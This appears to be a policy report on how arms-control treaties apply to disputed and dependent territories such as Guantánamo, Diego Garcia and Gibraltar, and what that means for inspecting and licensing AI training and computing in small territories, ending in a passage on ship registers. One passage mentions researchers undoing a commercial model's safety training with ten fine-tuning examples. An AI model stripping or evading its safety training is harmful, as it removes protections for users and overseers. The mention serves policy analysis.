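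Spain, which claims Gibraltar, took a more useful approach that let it accept Britain's duty to carry out the treaty there without conceding that Britain owns the territory. In December 2005 it told the UN that it understood Britain to have extended the convention to Gibraltar only because the territory was a place under British "jurisdiction or control", and that the notice therefore did not prejudge Gibraltar's legal status or Spain's claim. Argentina could have said the same about the Falklands, but it contested the extension itself.

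The dispute would matter in practice if inspectors had to visit the Falklands. The OPCW would presumably arrange the visit with London, because only Britain can give inspectors access. Argentina could then protest that an international body had treated the islands as British. A statement like Spain's, agreed before any visit, would make such a protest less likely.

### Guantánamo Bay

Cuba's dispute with the United States over Guantánamo Bay directly affects inspections. Cuba regards the American lease as fraudulent and the naval base there as an illegal occupation. On 29 April 1997, the day it ratified the convention, Cuba declared that it "does not assume any responsibility" for the base, because it has no jurisdiction there and does not know whether the United States keeps chemical weapons on the site. It also claimed the right to require any inspection team bound for the base to enter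 through a point of Cuba's choosing in Cuban territory.

Cuba therefore disclaims responsibility for Guantánamo because it doesn't control the territory, but still claims a say over access because it holds legal title to it. It has maintained that disclaimer since. In 2021 it made a similar declaration about Guantánamo under the treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

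The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for places that one state owns and another controls. Each party must report any chemical weapons that another state holds on the party's territory in a place the party does not control. Cuba's disclaimer was a response to this provision. For inspections, the convention distinguishes between the inspected state, which runs the site, and the host state, on whose territory it lies. At Guantánamo, the United States is the inspected state and must open the base and answer for what inspectors find, while Cuba, as the host state, must help them get there. The United States ratified the convention four days before it entered into force, so the ban covers the base despite Cuba's disclaimer.

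The inspectors' route is less settled. Under the convention's verification annex, as reprinted by Acts Online, the inspected state or host state "shall ensure its immediate entry into the territory" for an inspection team. The annex does not cover the case where both states insist on being the one to admit the team. The United States would probably want to fly inspectors straight to the base's airfield, which Cuba could treat as a violation of its sovereignty. If the team came through Cuba, it would have to cross a guarded military boundary, and the United States might worry that it had accepted Cuba's right to control access.

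Nobody seems to have tested the convention's inspection rules in the British territories. Routine inspections go to sites that a party has declared. A party can also demand a challenge inspection of any site it suspects, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules work much less well if the state in control of a site has not joined. If the United States had not joined, Cuba would have had to take every necessary step to get inspectors into the American base at Guantanamo Bay, with almost no means of doing so. The American base on Diego Garcia involves three governments, since Britain runs the territory and Mauritius claims it.

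### Inspecting a data centre

Suppose an AI treaty with the same inspection rules applied to a data centre on a leased base, and another party suspected that somebody was training an unlicensed model there. The state running the base would have to admit inspectors, and the state that owned the land would have to let them pass. If the two states had not agreed on a route in advance, the inspectors could be stuck at an airport until the states agreed on one.

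That delay would probably do more harm at a data centre than at a chemical plant. In a challenge inspection, the convention gives the inspected state up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let the inspectors into the site. Traces of a nerve agent can remain in pipes and soil for much longer, but the operator of a data centre could stop a training run and delete its records within a few hours. An AI treaty would therefore need to settle the route before anyone requested an inspection, and it might need on-site equipment whose records the operator could not erase.

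Inspectors could make some checks without entering the site. Satellite images can show a large building and its cooling equipment, and chip makers' sales records can show where the chips went. Neither would show what the chips were computing, so inspectors would still have to enter if the treaty limited particular training runs.

The state that owns the land would also be a poor source of information about a leased base. Cuba could not report what was at Guantánamo because it could not inspect the base. If an AI treaty relied on parties to declare large data centres, the state controlling a leased base would have to declare any located there, and so would the home state of the company running the computers.

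## Diego Garcia and the African nuclear-weapon-free zone

The Treaty of Pelindaba bans nuclear weapons from Africa and nearby islands, and its map includes the Chagos Islands. The ban has little effect there because Mauritius, which has joined the treaty and claims the islands, does not control them. Britain governs them but has joined only two of the treaty's protocols. The United States, which supplies most of the staff at the military base on Diego Garcia, has ratified none. A 2025 agreement, which is not in force and may never be, would recognise Mauritius as sovereign and leave Britain in control of Diego Garcia for 99 years. Mauritius would then have to keep nuclear weapons off an island it could not inspect. An AI treaty could create the same problem wherever one state runs a base on another's land.

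### What the treaty forbids

African states signed the treaty in Cairo on 11 April 1996, and it entered into force on 15 July 2009. The treaty, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty*, bars parties from making or possessing nuclear weapons anywhere. Article 4 requires each party to prohibit "in its territory, the stationing of any nuclear explosive device". Stationing includes storage, deployment and transport on land.

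The same article lets each party decide whether to allow visits by foreign ships and aircraft. Oluyemi Adeniji, the Nigerian diplomat who chaired the drafting, writes in UNIDIR's *The Treaty of Pelindaba on the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone* that Ethiopia wanted a time limit because it feared that a long visit could amount to stationing. The drafters set no limit and added only that visits must not prejudice the treaty's purposes.

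States outside Africa can join only the protocols:

- Under Protocol I, the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties.
- Under Protocol II, the same five promise not to test nuclear weapons in the zone.
- Under Protocol III, France and Spain would apply the treaty's main rules in territories in the zone for which they are responsible "de jure or de facto", meaning in law or in fact.

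Britain ratified Protocols I and II in 2001. The United States has signed both. When President Obama asked the Senate to approve them in 2011, he said joining would require no change in American law, policy or practice, according to *Senate Treaty Document 112-3*.

Article 2 of each protocol also forbids its parties to contribute to any act that violates the main treaty. According to Adeniji, the drafters had Diego Garcia in mind and worried that a nuclear power might control a territory through an agreement with the state legally responsible for it.

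### The map and its note

The treaty's map shows the Chagos Archipelago and Diego Garcia with the note "without prejudice to the question of sovereignty". Britain takes this to mean that the islands are outside the zone unless it consents, but the drafting history makes that interpretation hard to accept.

Britain and France had proposed drawing a box around the islands, with a note excluding the area inside from the zone. Mauritius rejected this because it considered the islands its own territory. Adeniji then suggested a note reserving sovereignty and the islands' "future status". Britain would agree only if the note also reserved their present and future status in relation to the zone, which Mauritius refused. The drafters adopted Adeniji's version without Britain's addition, and African foreign ministers later removed the words about future status.

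Sand (2009), in *African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in Force*, adds a comparison with the Antarctic Treaty, which also sets sovereignty disputes aside. Nobody seems to think that treaty excludes the British Antarctic Territory.

When Britain signed the protocols in 1996, it declared that it accepted no obligations under them for the British Indian Ocean Territory. The United States declared that the treaty did not apply to British or American activities there, since neither state was a party to it. This argument is sound for Britain and the United States, but Mauritius ratified the treaty that April and is still bound by it.

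Protocol III could have closed the gap if Britain had joined it, but the drafters left Britain off the list of eligible states. They did so because Mauritius did not want the treaty to treat Britain as responsible for the islands, and Britain wanted the islands outside the zone altogether.

### What the 2025 agreement provides

Britain and Mauritius signed their agreement on the Chagos Archipelago on 22 May 2025. *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Mauritius concerning the Chagos Archipelago* (Bagheri, 2025) reprints it with a commentary. Article 1 makes Mauritius sovereign over all the islands, including Diego Garcia. Under Article 2, Mauritius authorises Britain to exercise Mauritian rights on Diego Garcia as far as the base requires, and Britain may run the base jointly with the United States.

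Annex 1 gives Britain "unrestricted" control over weapons storage and the deployment of "lethal capabilities" on Diego Garcia, and over who and what enters. The annex defines "unrestricted" as requiring neither permission nor notification. Britain must promptly tell Mauritius about any armed attack on another state launched directly from the base, but Britain and the United States need not tell anyone else what is stored there.

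Three paragraphs of Article 7 deal with other treaties. In the first, each side confirms that none of its existing obligations conflicts with the agreement, and that the agreement does not change them unless it expressly provides otherwise. In the second, each side promises not to take on conflicting obligations later. Under the third, Article 7(3), the agreement does not impose duties on either side under a treaty it has not joined, or under one it has joined that "is not applicable to the territory covered by this Agreement".

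### The argument in Parliament

In November 2025 Baroness Goldie, a former Conservative defence minister, asked whether Mauritius's membership of the Treaty of Pelindaba would stop Britain from basing its nuclear-armed submarines at Diego Garcia, or the United States from keeping nuclear weapons there. She thought the agreement contradicted itself. Annex 1 gave Britain unrestricted control over lethal capabilities, but Article 7(1) preserved Mauritius's existing duties, and she could find no express exception for nuclear weapons. Lord Coaker, the defence minister, replied that the British, Mauritian and American governments saw no contradiction, according to Parallel Parliament's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill Debate* (2025).

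An amendment proposed in January would have required Britain to seek a guarantee that Mauritius would not enforce the Treaty of Pelindaba at the base, according to Parallel Parliament's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill Debate* (2026). The amendment would also have returned sovereignty over the base to Britain if Mauritius did enforce the treaty there.

In a letter to Goldie on 8 January, Coaker (2026) gave the government's fullest answer. Coaker wrote that Britain was not a party to Pelindaba, and that Protocols I and II dealt with using, threatening to use and testing nuclear weapons. According to the letter, neither Britain nor Mauritius had received a complaint under the treaty. Coaker added that, under Article 7(3), the agreement would not impose other treaties on Britain, and that a legal disagreement would not entitle Mauritius to end it. Coaker repeated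 that Britain neither confirms nor denies the location of nuclear weapons.

Some critics overstated the treaty's effect. The treaty lets an African commission based in South Africa ask the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect. The commission may also send observers and set up its own inspections, but South Africa has no special right to enter the base. Sir Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that he understood South Africa would carry out inspections (Lewis (2026), in *Foreign Affairs*). Amending the treaty to lift the ban would require a two-thirds vote and then ratification by a majority of parties, although McCaffrey (2026), in *Mauritius could prohibit storage of nuclear weapons on Chagos Islands*, reported that all 50 signatories would have to agree.

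Mauritius has recently said much less about the question than British politicians have. During the drafting in the 1990s, its foreign minister called it "absolutely essential" that African states insist on including the islands in the zone. According to Bashfield, a researcher at La Trobe University, Mauritius later indicated that it would let the American base continue if it regained the islands. By signing Article 7(1), it confirmed that the agreement was compatible with its treaty obligations. It has not publicly explained how it would apply the ban to a base it does not control.

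### Which reading the texts support

The British government is right that the agreement would not make Britain a party to Pelindaba. Article 7(3) mainly confirms the general rule that a treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it.

Article 7(3) does not help Mauritius, however. Mauritius has joined the Treaty of Pelindaba, so it could rely on the paragraph only by arguing that the treaty does not apply to the Chagos Islands, which is the opposite of what it argued in the 1990s. Once Britain recognised Mauritius as sovereign, the dispute that the note on the map preserves would be over, and Diego Garcia would be Mauritian territory inside the zone. Britain and Mauritius also cannot by themselves cancel a duty that Mauritius owes to every other party to the treaty.

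The two treaties are compatible as long as nobody stations nuclear weapons on the island. "Unrestricted" in Annex 1 means without asking Mauritius, and Article 4 of the agreement separately requires activities at the base to comply with international law. On this reading, the agreement would have the following effects:

| Activity at Diego Garcia | Position under Pelindaba if Mauritius became sovereign |
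|---|---|
| A nuclear-powered submarine without nuclear weapons docks | Allowed, because the treaty bans weapons and not propulsion |
| B-2 bombers operate without nuclear weapons | Allowed, even though the aircraft could carry them |
| A nuclear-armed ship calls briefly | Allowed if Mauritius permits visits, as the agreement appears to do in advance |
| Nuclear-armed submarines use the island as a permanent base | Probably stationing, which Mauritius must prohibit |
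| The United States stores warheads ashore | Stationing, which Mauritius must prohibit |

In the last case, Britain might also break its own obligations. Letting the United States store warheads that Mauritius had a duty to prohibit would arguably contribute to a violation of the treaty, which Article 2 of the protocols forbids. Coaker's letter does not address this article. Britain could point to its 1996 declaration that the protocols created no obligations for the territory, but that declaration relied on British sovereignty, which Britain would give up under the agreement.

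The ban would be very hard to enforce. The treaty's complaints procedure covers its own parties and those of Protocol III, not parties to Protocol II, as Coaker described it. African states could therefore complain about Mauritius but not about Britain. Mauritius would then have to give inspectors full access to an island whose entrances Britain controls, leaving it in much the same position as Cuba at Guantánamo. Nor could Mauritius cite nuclear weapons as grounds for ending its agreement with Britain, because Article 15 of that agreement allows this only if Britain fails to pay or in certain cases of armed attack or threatened attack. The critics were probably right about Mauritius's legal duty, but the government was right that this duty would be unlikely to stop American operations.

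### Where the agreement stands

The agreement cannot enter into force until both countries complete their domestic procedures, and Britain has not. In January 2026, the government postponed further debate on its bill in the House of Lords after a Conservative amendment claimed that ratification would breach a 1966 agreement with the United States. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) rejects that argument as a misreading.

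That month President Trump, whose administration had welcomed the agreement in 2025, called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". The bill ran out of time when the parliamentary session ended in May, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). In September, an MP asked whether the government would bring the bill back, and the government made no commitment (UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026)). Later that month Trump called the agreement a "terrible deal" at his first meeting with the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, then said that officials were reviewing the agreement and that it could not go ahead without American support.

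Opponents of the agreement have their own bill, which would require a referendum of Chagossians and keep Diego Garcia British. The government opposes it, and the Lords have postponed its next stage from 1 December to an unspecified date in 2027, according to allAfrica's *L'offensive parlementaire contre l'accord avec le pays reportée à 2027* (2026). At the end of 2026, Britain still governs the islands, and whether they are in the zone is still disputed.

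### How Latin America brought in outside states

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American states opened for signature in 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Four outside states had territories there. Under its Additional Protocol I, each could apply the ban in territories for which it was responsible, in law or in fact. It also had to accept safeguards, which are IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. All four eventually joined:

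| State | Examples of territories | Ratified Protocol I | Safeguards agreement under the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Cayman Islands, Falkland Islands | 1969 | Signed in 1993, but still not in force in the late 2010s |
| Netherlands | Aruba, Curaçao | 1971 | In force from 1975 |
| United States | Puerto Rico, Guantánamo Bay | 1981 | In force from 1989 |
| France | Martinique, French Guiana | 1992 | In force from 2007 |

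The protocol succeeded partly because a state could accept the ban without settling who owned the land. Britain could accept it for the Falklands despite Argentina's claim, and the United States could accept it for a base in Cuba. During the 1982 Falklands War, some British warships carried nuclear depth charges. The British government later said the weapons had never entered the islands' territorial waters, which suggests it took the ban seriously even in wartime.

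Pelindaba's Protocol III also refers to responsibility in law or in fact. Its weakness is that it names only France and Spain as states that may join. Tlatelolco's protocol was open to any outside state with territory in the zone, so its drafters did not have to decide which claims to recognise.

Tlatelolco was also politically easier. After the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States had a strong interest in keeping nuclear weapons out of the region, and the treaty did not stop its nuclear-armed ships from passing through. Diego Garcia was much more valuable to the United States as a base for nuclear-capable forces. Better wording in Protocol III would probably not have persuaded Britain to join while its closest ally wanted the island outside the zone.

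Even so, the last of the four ratifications came 25 years after the treaty opened for signature, and safeguards took longer. As with chemical weapons in the British territories, the delay mattered little, because none of the Caribbean territories was likely to build a bomb.

### AI computing on a leased base

Armed forces could want AI computing on a base to analyse satellite images or intercepted signals close to where they operate. Diego Garcia seems an unlikely site for training the largest models, because it is remote and cannot draw power from an outside grid. A base in a populous country would be more practical, and the host government might have just as little power to inspect it.

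Under the 2025 agreement, Britain could authorise new electronic systems and develop land on Diego Garcia for defence purposes without telling Mauritius. Mauritius would keep the right to regulate commercial activity unrelated to the base, but could use it only with the agreement of a joint commission in which each government would have a veto. A company running servers under a military contract would probably count as part of the base and so fall outside that right.

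Suppose Mauritius and Britain had both joined an AI treaty that required licences for large training runs, but the United States had not. If the treaty covered only each party's territory, Mauritius would have to license large training runs at an American data centre on Diego Garcia, although it could not enter the site. If the treaty covered places under a party's "jurisdiction or control", Britain would have to act as well. Britain has some influence over what the United States does there. ABC News reported that in 2026 Britain initially refused to let American forces use the base to attack Iran, and then allowed only limited defensive operations.

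If an AI treaty exempted military AI, its duties would not apply to military projects, whatever the treaty said about territory. The AI Convention already excludes national defence. Under such an exemption, a government could place a project on a base and describe it as military, even if the model also had civilian uses. Drafters could limit this by requiring the state that runs the base to declare any computing above a certain size, but not its purpose.

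A lease can also restrict which treaties the landowner may join. Article 7(2) of the 2025 agreement might prevent Mauritius from accepting an AI treaty that gave foreign inspectors access to Diego Garcia, unless Britain cooperated or the treaty let Mauritius exclude the island.

Letters attached to the same agreement contain a possible solution. They cover monitoring stations on Diego Garcia that help detect nuclear tests under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Britain and Mauritius said that the test-ban organisation's documents would describe the stations as being in Mauritius, while Britain would remain responsible for running them. The two governments would seek an arrangement under which the organisation needed consent from both for major work, and neither could unreasonably refuse. An AI treaty could use similar terms for equipment that measures a data centre's power use, if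 the governments agreed to them before anyone built the data centre.

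## What AI activity a small territory can host

Hardly any small territory could power one of the largest AI training sites of 2026, and no company appears to have started building one there. Greenland could become an exception in the 2030s, because its government is offering developers enough hydropower for a site of that size. Running or modifying an existing model takes far less electricity, so almost any territory could host that work. A company can also register its parent company in a territory, or rent computing abroad from an office there, without putting any machines in the territory. Several of China's largest AI developers already have parent companies in the Cayman Islands.

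### Power and chips for training

The largest training sites of 2026 need about one gigawatt of electricity, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Meta said in 2025 that it would open a site of that size in Ohio in 2026. Fermi, an American developer, had aimed to bring about 1.1 gigawatts online in Texas by the end of 2026. Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026) cites an April estimate that Fermi's first buildings would not be ready before May 2027, even if the company found a main tenant immediately.

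*Aker and Nscale to build OpenAI's largest data center in Europe* describes a planned data centre in northern Norway with 100,000 Nvidia chips and 230 megawatts of capacity, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site could run roughly 435,000 chips.

| Territory | Electricity system | How many such systems make one gigawatt | Chips it could power if everything else were switched off |
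|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey | 163 MW peak demand, winter 2025–26 | 6 | 71,000 |
| Gibraltar | About 80 MW capacity, 2020 | 12.5 | 35,000 |
| Bermuda | 164 MW capacity, 2025 | 6 | 71,000 |
| Guam | Roughly 260 MW peak demand | 4 | 113,000 |
| Greenland | 190 MW capacity, 2023 | 5 | 83,000 |

Running a single leading site would take about 6.1 times Bermuda's present power system (1,000 ÷ 164.3), in addition to the system its residents already need. *The National Electricity Sector Policy of Bermuda* (Government of Bermuda, 2026) describes an isolated grid with little land to expand on, heavy dependence on imported fuel and prices well above the global average, so a developer looking for cheap power would have little reason to go there.

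Jersey's electricity limit is less fixed, because the island imports about 95% of its electricity from France, according to Jersey Electricity's *Interim Report FY2026* (2026), and a developer could in principle pay for a larger undersea cable. The figure for Greenland in IRENA's *Energy Profile* of the territory overstates what a single site could use, because no common grid links Greenland's towns. Hong Kong's power system is dozens of times the size of Jersey's.

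These comparisons are with the leading sites. If a treaty set its licensing threshold much lower, a small territory could host a training run that needed a licence. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶.

Gibraltar's power station has a capacity of about 80 MW, according to the Government of Gibraltar's *Waterport Power Station is decommissioned* (2020). The Gibraltar Chronicle reported a record peak demand of 42.3 MW in January 2017. If peak demand is still about the same, the station has about 38 MW to spare, enough to run about 16,000 recent Nvidia chips. Each chip can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so together they would pass the EU threshold in about a week and the Californian one in about ten weeks.

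Gibraltar would have no reserve if a generator failed during those weeks, and nobody is known to have proposed such a run. In three months, a one-gigawatt site could also perform over 30 times as many operations as California's threshold. But drafters who set a threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations can't assume that small territories are physically unable to reach it.

### Gibraltar's proposed data centre

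Gibraltar has the most advanced proposal for a large data centre in any British territory. Pelagos Data Centres announced it in September 2025 at an event in the chief minister's offices. The company plans to build up to 250 MW of capacity by 2033, in five phases on a 20,000-square-metre site near the port, according to the Government of Gibraltar's *Pelagos Data Centres unveils ambitious plan for new 250MW facility* (2025). Computer Weekly's *Gibraltar government backs plans to build 250MW datacentre on island* reports that it would be the company's first data centre.

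The finished data centre would need about three times the capacity of Gibraltar's power station. Pelagos says the centre would not use the public grid and would run on renewable energy, with back-up generators on site (GBC's *Data centre would not draw power from Gibraltar’s electricity grid, says Pelagos* (2026)). Solar panels over the whole site would produce about 4 MW at midday, so the renewable energy would have to come from elsewhere.

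The project is supposed to attract about £1.8 billion of investment, which probably covers the building and its power equipment but not the chips. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive put the full cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion. At that rate, 250 MW would cost at least $12 billion. Somebody else, presumably the tenants, would have to pay for the chips and would decide whether the site was used for training models, running them or neither.

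Pelagos hopes to start building in 2027 if it gets approval, but Chief Minister Fabian Picardo told parliament on 19 November 2026 that the government had not yet decided. Key technical details were still missing more than a year after the announcement, and the project needs an independent environmental assessment, according to GBC's *Chief Minister says North Mole data centre could be stopped* (2026). The opposition GSD party has promised to stop the project if elected (GBC's *GSD says it would stop proposed data centre project at North Mole* (2026)).

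If Pelagos builds all five phases, the site could hold about 109,000 chips in 2033, a quarter of what a leading site holds in 2026. That would be small for 2033 if the industry kept growing, but it would still be well above the thresholds in current laws, and Britain would have a concrete reason to ask Gibraltar to accept an AI treaty. The planning process gives both governments time to settle the question before any chips arrive.

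### Greenland's hydropower

The Greenland proposal is much larger than Gibraltar's but less advanced. Its promoters are Drew Horn, a former Trump administration official who runs the American firm GreenMet, and Svend Hardenberg, a former head of the Greenlandic prime minister's department. *Former Trump staffer, ex-Greenland official plan ‘world’s largest’ AI data center* (Thorsson, 2026) reports that they want to build a data center at Kangerlussuaq, on the west coast, starting with 300 MW in 2027 and reaching 1,500 MW by 2028. The full 1,500 MW would be almost eight times Greenland's total generating capacity in 2023.

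Horn told CNBC that investors had made binding commitments for half the cost of the first phase and half the cost of the last. BeBeez's *Pence aide pitches gigawatt-scale data center campus for Greenland* (2026) reported at the time that the project had neither land nor approvals. In February, Hardenberg's company signed a letter of intent with another American firm, AmForge, but their press release did not explain the financing. *Plans Advance for Large AI Data Center in Greenland* summarises a report by the broadcaster KNR that Greenland's energy ministry had no record of an application.

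By December the two men were still promoting the idea, with no sign that building had begun. Trapnell (2026), in *Greenland Could Become New Frontier for Oil and Data Centers*, quotes the head of an oil exploration company there, who said that a data centre first needs energy. Existing facilities are tiny. Nuuk, the capital, has one or two data centres, depending on the source, and builders are working on another that costs about $21 million, according to World Construction Network.

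The 2028 date looks unrealistic, at least for hydropower. The promoters are interested in two undeveloped sites, Tasersiaq and Tarsartuup Tasersua, but Greenland's government only began accepting applications to develop them on 24 November 2026. *Greenland's Terms for Hydropower* (Teige, 2026) explains that companies have until 1 May 2027 to apply, and that those that qualify will then make final offers. Construction would take several more years. The promoters also plan to burn liquefied natural gas from barges in the fjord, which might be quicker.

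Project documents estimate that the two hydropower sites could produce 9,600 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 1.1 gigawatts. That would be enough to power one of the largest training sites of 2026, and is more than 15 times the electricity Greenland generated in 2022.

Bidders must bring at least one industrial project that will use the electricity. The government has not said which industry it wants, and a data centre is one of several possible buyers, according to an answer published by Greenland's parliament (Inatsisartut, 2025). Several companies have told the government they are considering data centres of up to one gigawatt and would lay their own undersea cables (Government of Greenland, 2026).

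Greenland had few rules ready for such a project at the start of 2026. In that answer, the minister responsible for energy told parliament that large data centres would be a new industry and that the government had not yet examined in detail whether its laws suited them. It planned to review data protection, cybersecurity, foreign investment and building ownership during the year. None of these subjects would by itself lead to a licence for training a model.

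The hydropower tender includes security screening of bidders. The government delayed the tender in October to take account of a new defence agreement with Denmark and the United States, which has provisions on investment in sensitive sectors. Screening might keep out a Chinese investor, for example, but it would not necessarily limit which AI models an American investor could train.

Greenland is therefore the most important small territory for treaty designers to consider when it comes to AI training. Selling its hydropower to an AI developer would give its government another reason to ask Denmark to exclude it from a treaty.

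### Running and modifying models

Running a model takes much less computing than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters that a company trained on 20 trillion tokens, and a single server with eight recent Nvidia chips:

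| Activity | Operations | Time on one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model from the start | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | About 48 years |
| Train it further on one billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | About 21 hours |
| Write an answer of 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁴ | A fraction of a second of its full capacity |

The server would draw less than 20 kilowatts, about as much as a public electric car charger. Jersey, Bermuda or Pitcairn's larger neighbours in the Pacific could supply that without building anything. Satellite images and electricity records would probably not reveal the server.

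Small changes to a model can have large effects. In 2023 American researchers largely undid the safety training of one of OpenAI's commercial models with ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's service for customising models, so the company could have refused them. Someone with a copy of a model on a private server needs nobody's permission to change it. The model could be one of the many that developers publish for download, or a stolen copy of one that its developer keeps private.

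Running a model for a large market takes far more equipment. One eight-chip server might serve a few hundred people at a time, depending on the model. If Pelagos completed its Gibraltar site and filled it with these servers, it could perhaps serve two or three million people at once. Serving users seems a more natural use of a mid-sized site close to Europe than training a leading model, although Pelagos's tenants would decide how to use it.

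A territorial gap is therefore much easier to exploit if a treaty regulates running or modifying models than if it regulates only the largest training runs. But a location's status as a dependent territory also matters less in that case, because a server that fits in an office can go almost anywhere, including the many states that would not join the treaty. Extending the treaty to Bermuda would remove only one possible location. For these activities, rules on who may hold a dangerous model or sell access to it would probably achieve more than rules on where the server is.

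There seem to be no public cases of anyone running or modifying a model in a dependent territory to avoid regulators. Few laws anywhere restrict these activities, so there has been little reason to do this.

### Parent companies in the Cayman Islands

Offshore incorporation is already common among AI developers, particularly Chinese ones. Publicly traded companies state where they are incorporated in their annual reports and listing documents. ByteDance, which is private, described its parent as a Cayman company in its 2024 lawsuit against the American law on TikTok.

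| Group | Where its parent company is incorporated | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Cayman Islands | Qwen |
| Tencent | Cayman Islands | Hunyuan |
| Baidu | Cayman Islands | Ernie |
| ByteDance | Cayman Islands | Doubao |
| MiniMax | Cayman Islands | MiniMax |
| Zhipu | Mainland China | GLM |
| Alphabet (Google) | Delaware, United States | Gemini |
| OpenAI | Delaware, United States | GPT |
| Anthropic | Delaware, United States | Claude |

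Most of these Chinese groups set up their parent companies in the Cayman Islands years before anyone proposed AI rules, because a Cayman parent makes it easier to raise money from foreign investors and list shares in New York or Hong Kong. The groups did not choose the islands to avoid such rules. Alibaba's parent is a holding company, and its subsidiaries and the Chinese companies it controls through contracts do the work.

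Suppose an AI treaty required each party to license large training runs by companies formed under its law, and Britain extended it to the Cayman Islands. The effect would depend on how the treaty treated subsidiaries. If it covered only the company that carries out the training, Alibaba's Cayman parent company would need no licence, because a subsidiary in China would run the data centre. The treaty would then have almost no effect on the group through Cayman.

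If the treaty also covered subsidiaries, a regulator in a territory of about 90,000 people would have to license the training runs of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The regulator could demand documents from each parent company and fine it, but could not send an inspector into a data centre in Hangzhou without China's consent. The Chinese government would almost certainly object to a British territory supervising China's leading AI developers.

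Holding companies might also respond to a strict licensing duty by simply moving to Singapore, because Cayman law lets a company transfer its registration to another country without closing down.

China could regulate all of this work far more easily than the Cayman Islands could, since most of the staff are in China. If China joined the treaty, its licensing law would cover the Chinese subsidiaries whether or not the Cayman Islands were covered. If China did not join, a Cayman duty would be a weak substitute. A narrower Cayman duty might still be worth having, such as requiring parent companies to disclose which subsidiaries train large models and where. The territory's authorities already collect company ownership information and could probably add this to it.

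The opposite mistake is to define a party's companies only by where they are registered. Such a treaty would treat Alibaba as a Cayman company rather than a Chinese one, and might not cover it at all if Britain excluded the Cayman Islands. Since October 2023, American chip export rules have taken into account where a buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so Alibaba counts as Chinese wherever its parent is registered.

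### Renting computing abroad

A developer in a small territory does not need local power at all. A Jersey company could rent 20,000 chips in Texas over the internet, train a model there and download the result. Several governments would have some power over the arrangement:

| Part of the arrangement | Who could regulate it | What they could require |
|---|---|---|
| The Jersey company and its staff | Jersey, or Britain if it legislated for the island | A licence before the company trains a large model anywhere |
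| The American firm that rents out the chips | United States | Checks on customers and reports of large training runs |
| The data centre in Texas | United States | Inspections and records of what the chips did |
| Sales of the finished model in London | United Kingdom | Conditions for putting the model on the market |

If the United States had joined the treaty and Britain had left Jersey out, the gap would be small, because the training would happen on American territory and the United States would have to license it if the treaty covered training there. The gap would be much wider if the data centre were in a country outside the treaty. No government would then have to license the run, unless the treaty also covered nationals abroad. Most people in Jersey are British citizens, so a rule covering nationals, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, could apply to the company's staff.

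The firm renting out the chips is probably the best one to regulate, because it knows how much computing each customer uses and can switch it off. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Such a rule would treat a customer in a territory like Jersey the same as one in a sovereign state like Japan. But a customer could conceal its identity by using a company registered in a territory where ownership is hard to check, so the public registers of company owners that Britain has struggled to obtain would help here too.

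Companies rent computing abroad to get around restrictions at home. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia, where they could use advanced Nvidia chips that American rules kept out of China. Both have Cayman parent companies, but the arrangement depended mainly on engineers in China and data centres in countries such as Malaysia. No public report seems to describe a developer renting computing through a dependent territory for the same purpose.

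American chip controls were slow to cover remote use. They applied to shipping a chip to a restricted country, but generally not to letting a customer there use it remotely. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the department control remote access more broadly. An AI treaty that counted only the chips physically in each territory would also miss remote use.

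### How chip export rules treat territories

American export rules usually treat a dependent territory like the state responsible for it. The Commerce Department keeps a list of countries that shows when an exporter needs a licence. If a territory is not on the list, the exporter follows the entry for the responsible state. The regulations give the example of the Cayman Islands, for which an exporter should use the United Kingdom's entry. A few territories, including Aruba and Macao, have their own entries.

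US territories are part of the United States under these rules, so sending chips from California to Guam or Puerto Rico is a domestic shipment and needs no export licence.

American rules generally let a data centre in the Cayman Islands buy advanced chips on the same terms as one in Manchester, provided its owners are not headquartered in a restricted country. British treaties, by contrast, do not cover the territories by default. If Britain ratified an AI treaty for the United Kingdom alone, the Cayman data centre would benefit from Britain's good standing without being bound by the treaty's duties.

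That combination could make a territory more attractive than many non-party states, which may need a licence to import the same chips. It also gives the United States a simple way to respond. The Commerce Department could give the Cayman Islands its own entry in the list and require a licence for every large shipment there until Britain extended the treaty. It did the reverse in 2020, when it ended Hong Kong's separate status.

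### Ships on territorial registers

Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Gibraltar, the Isle of Man and the British Virgin Islands can all register ships of any size. Ships registered there are British in law and fly a version of the British red ensign. Under the law of the sea, a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it flies, and that state must exercise jurisdiction over it.

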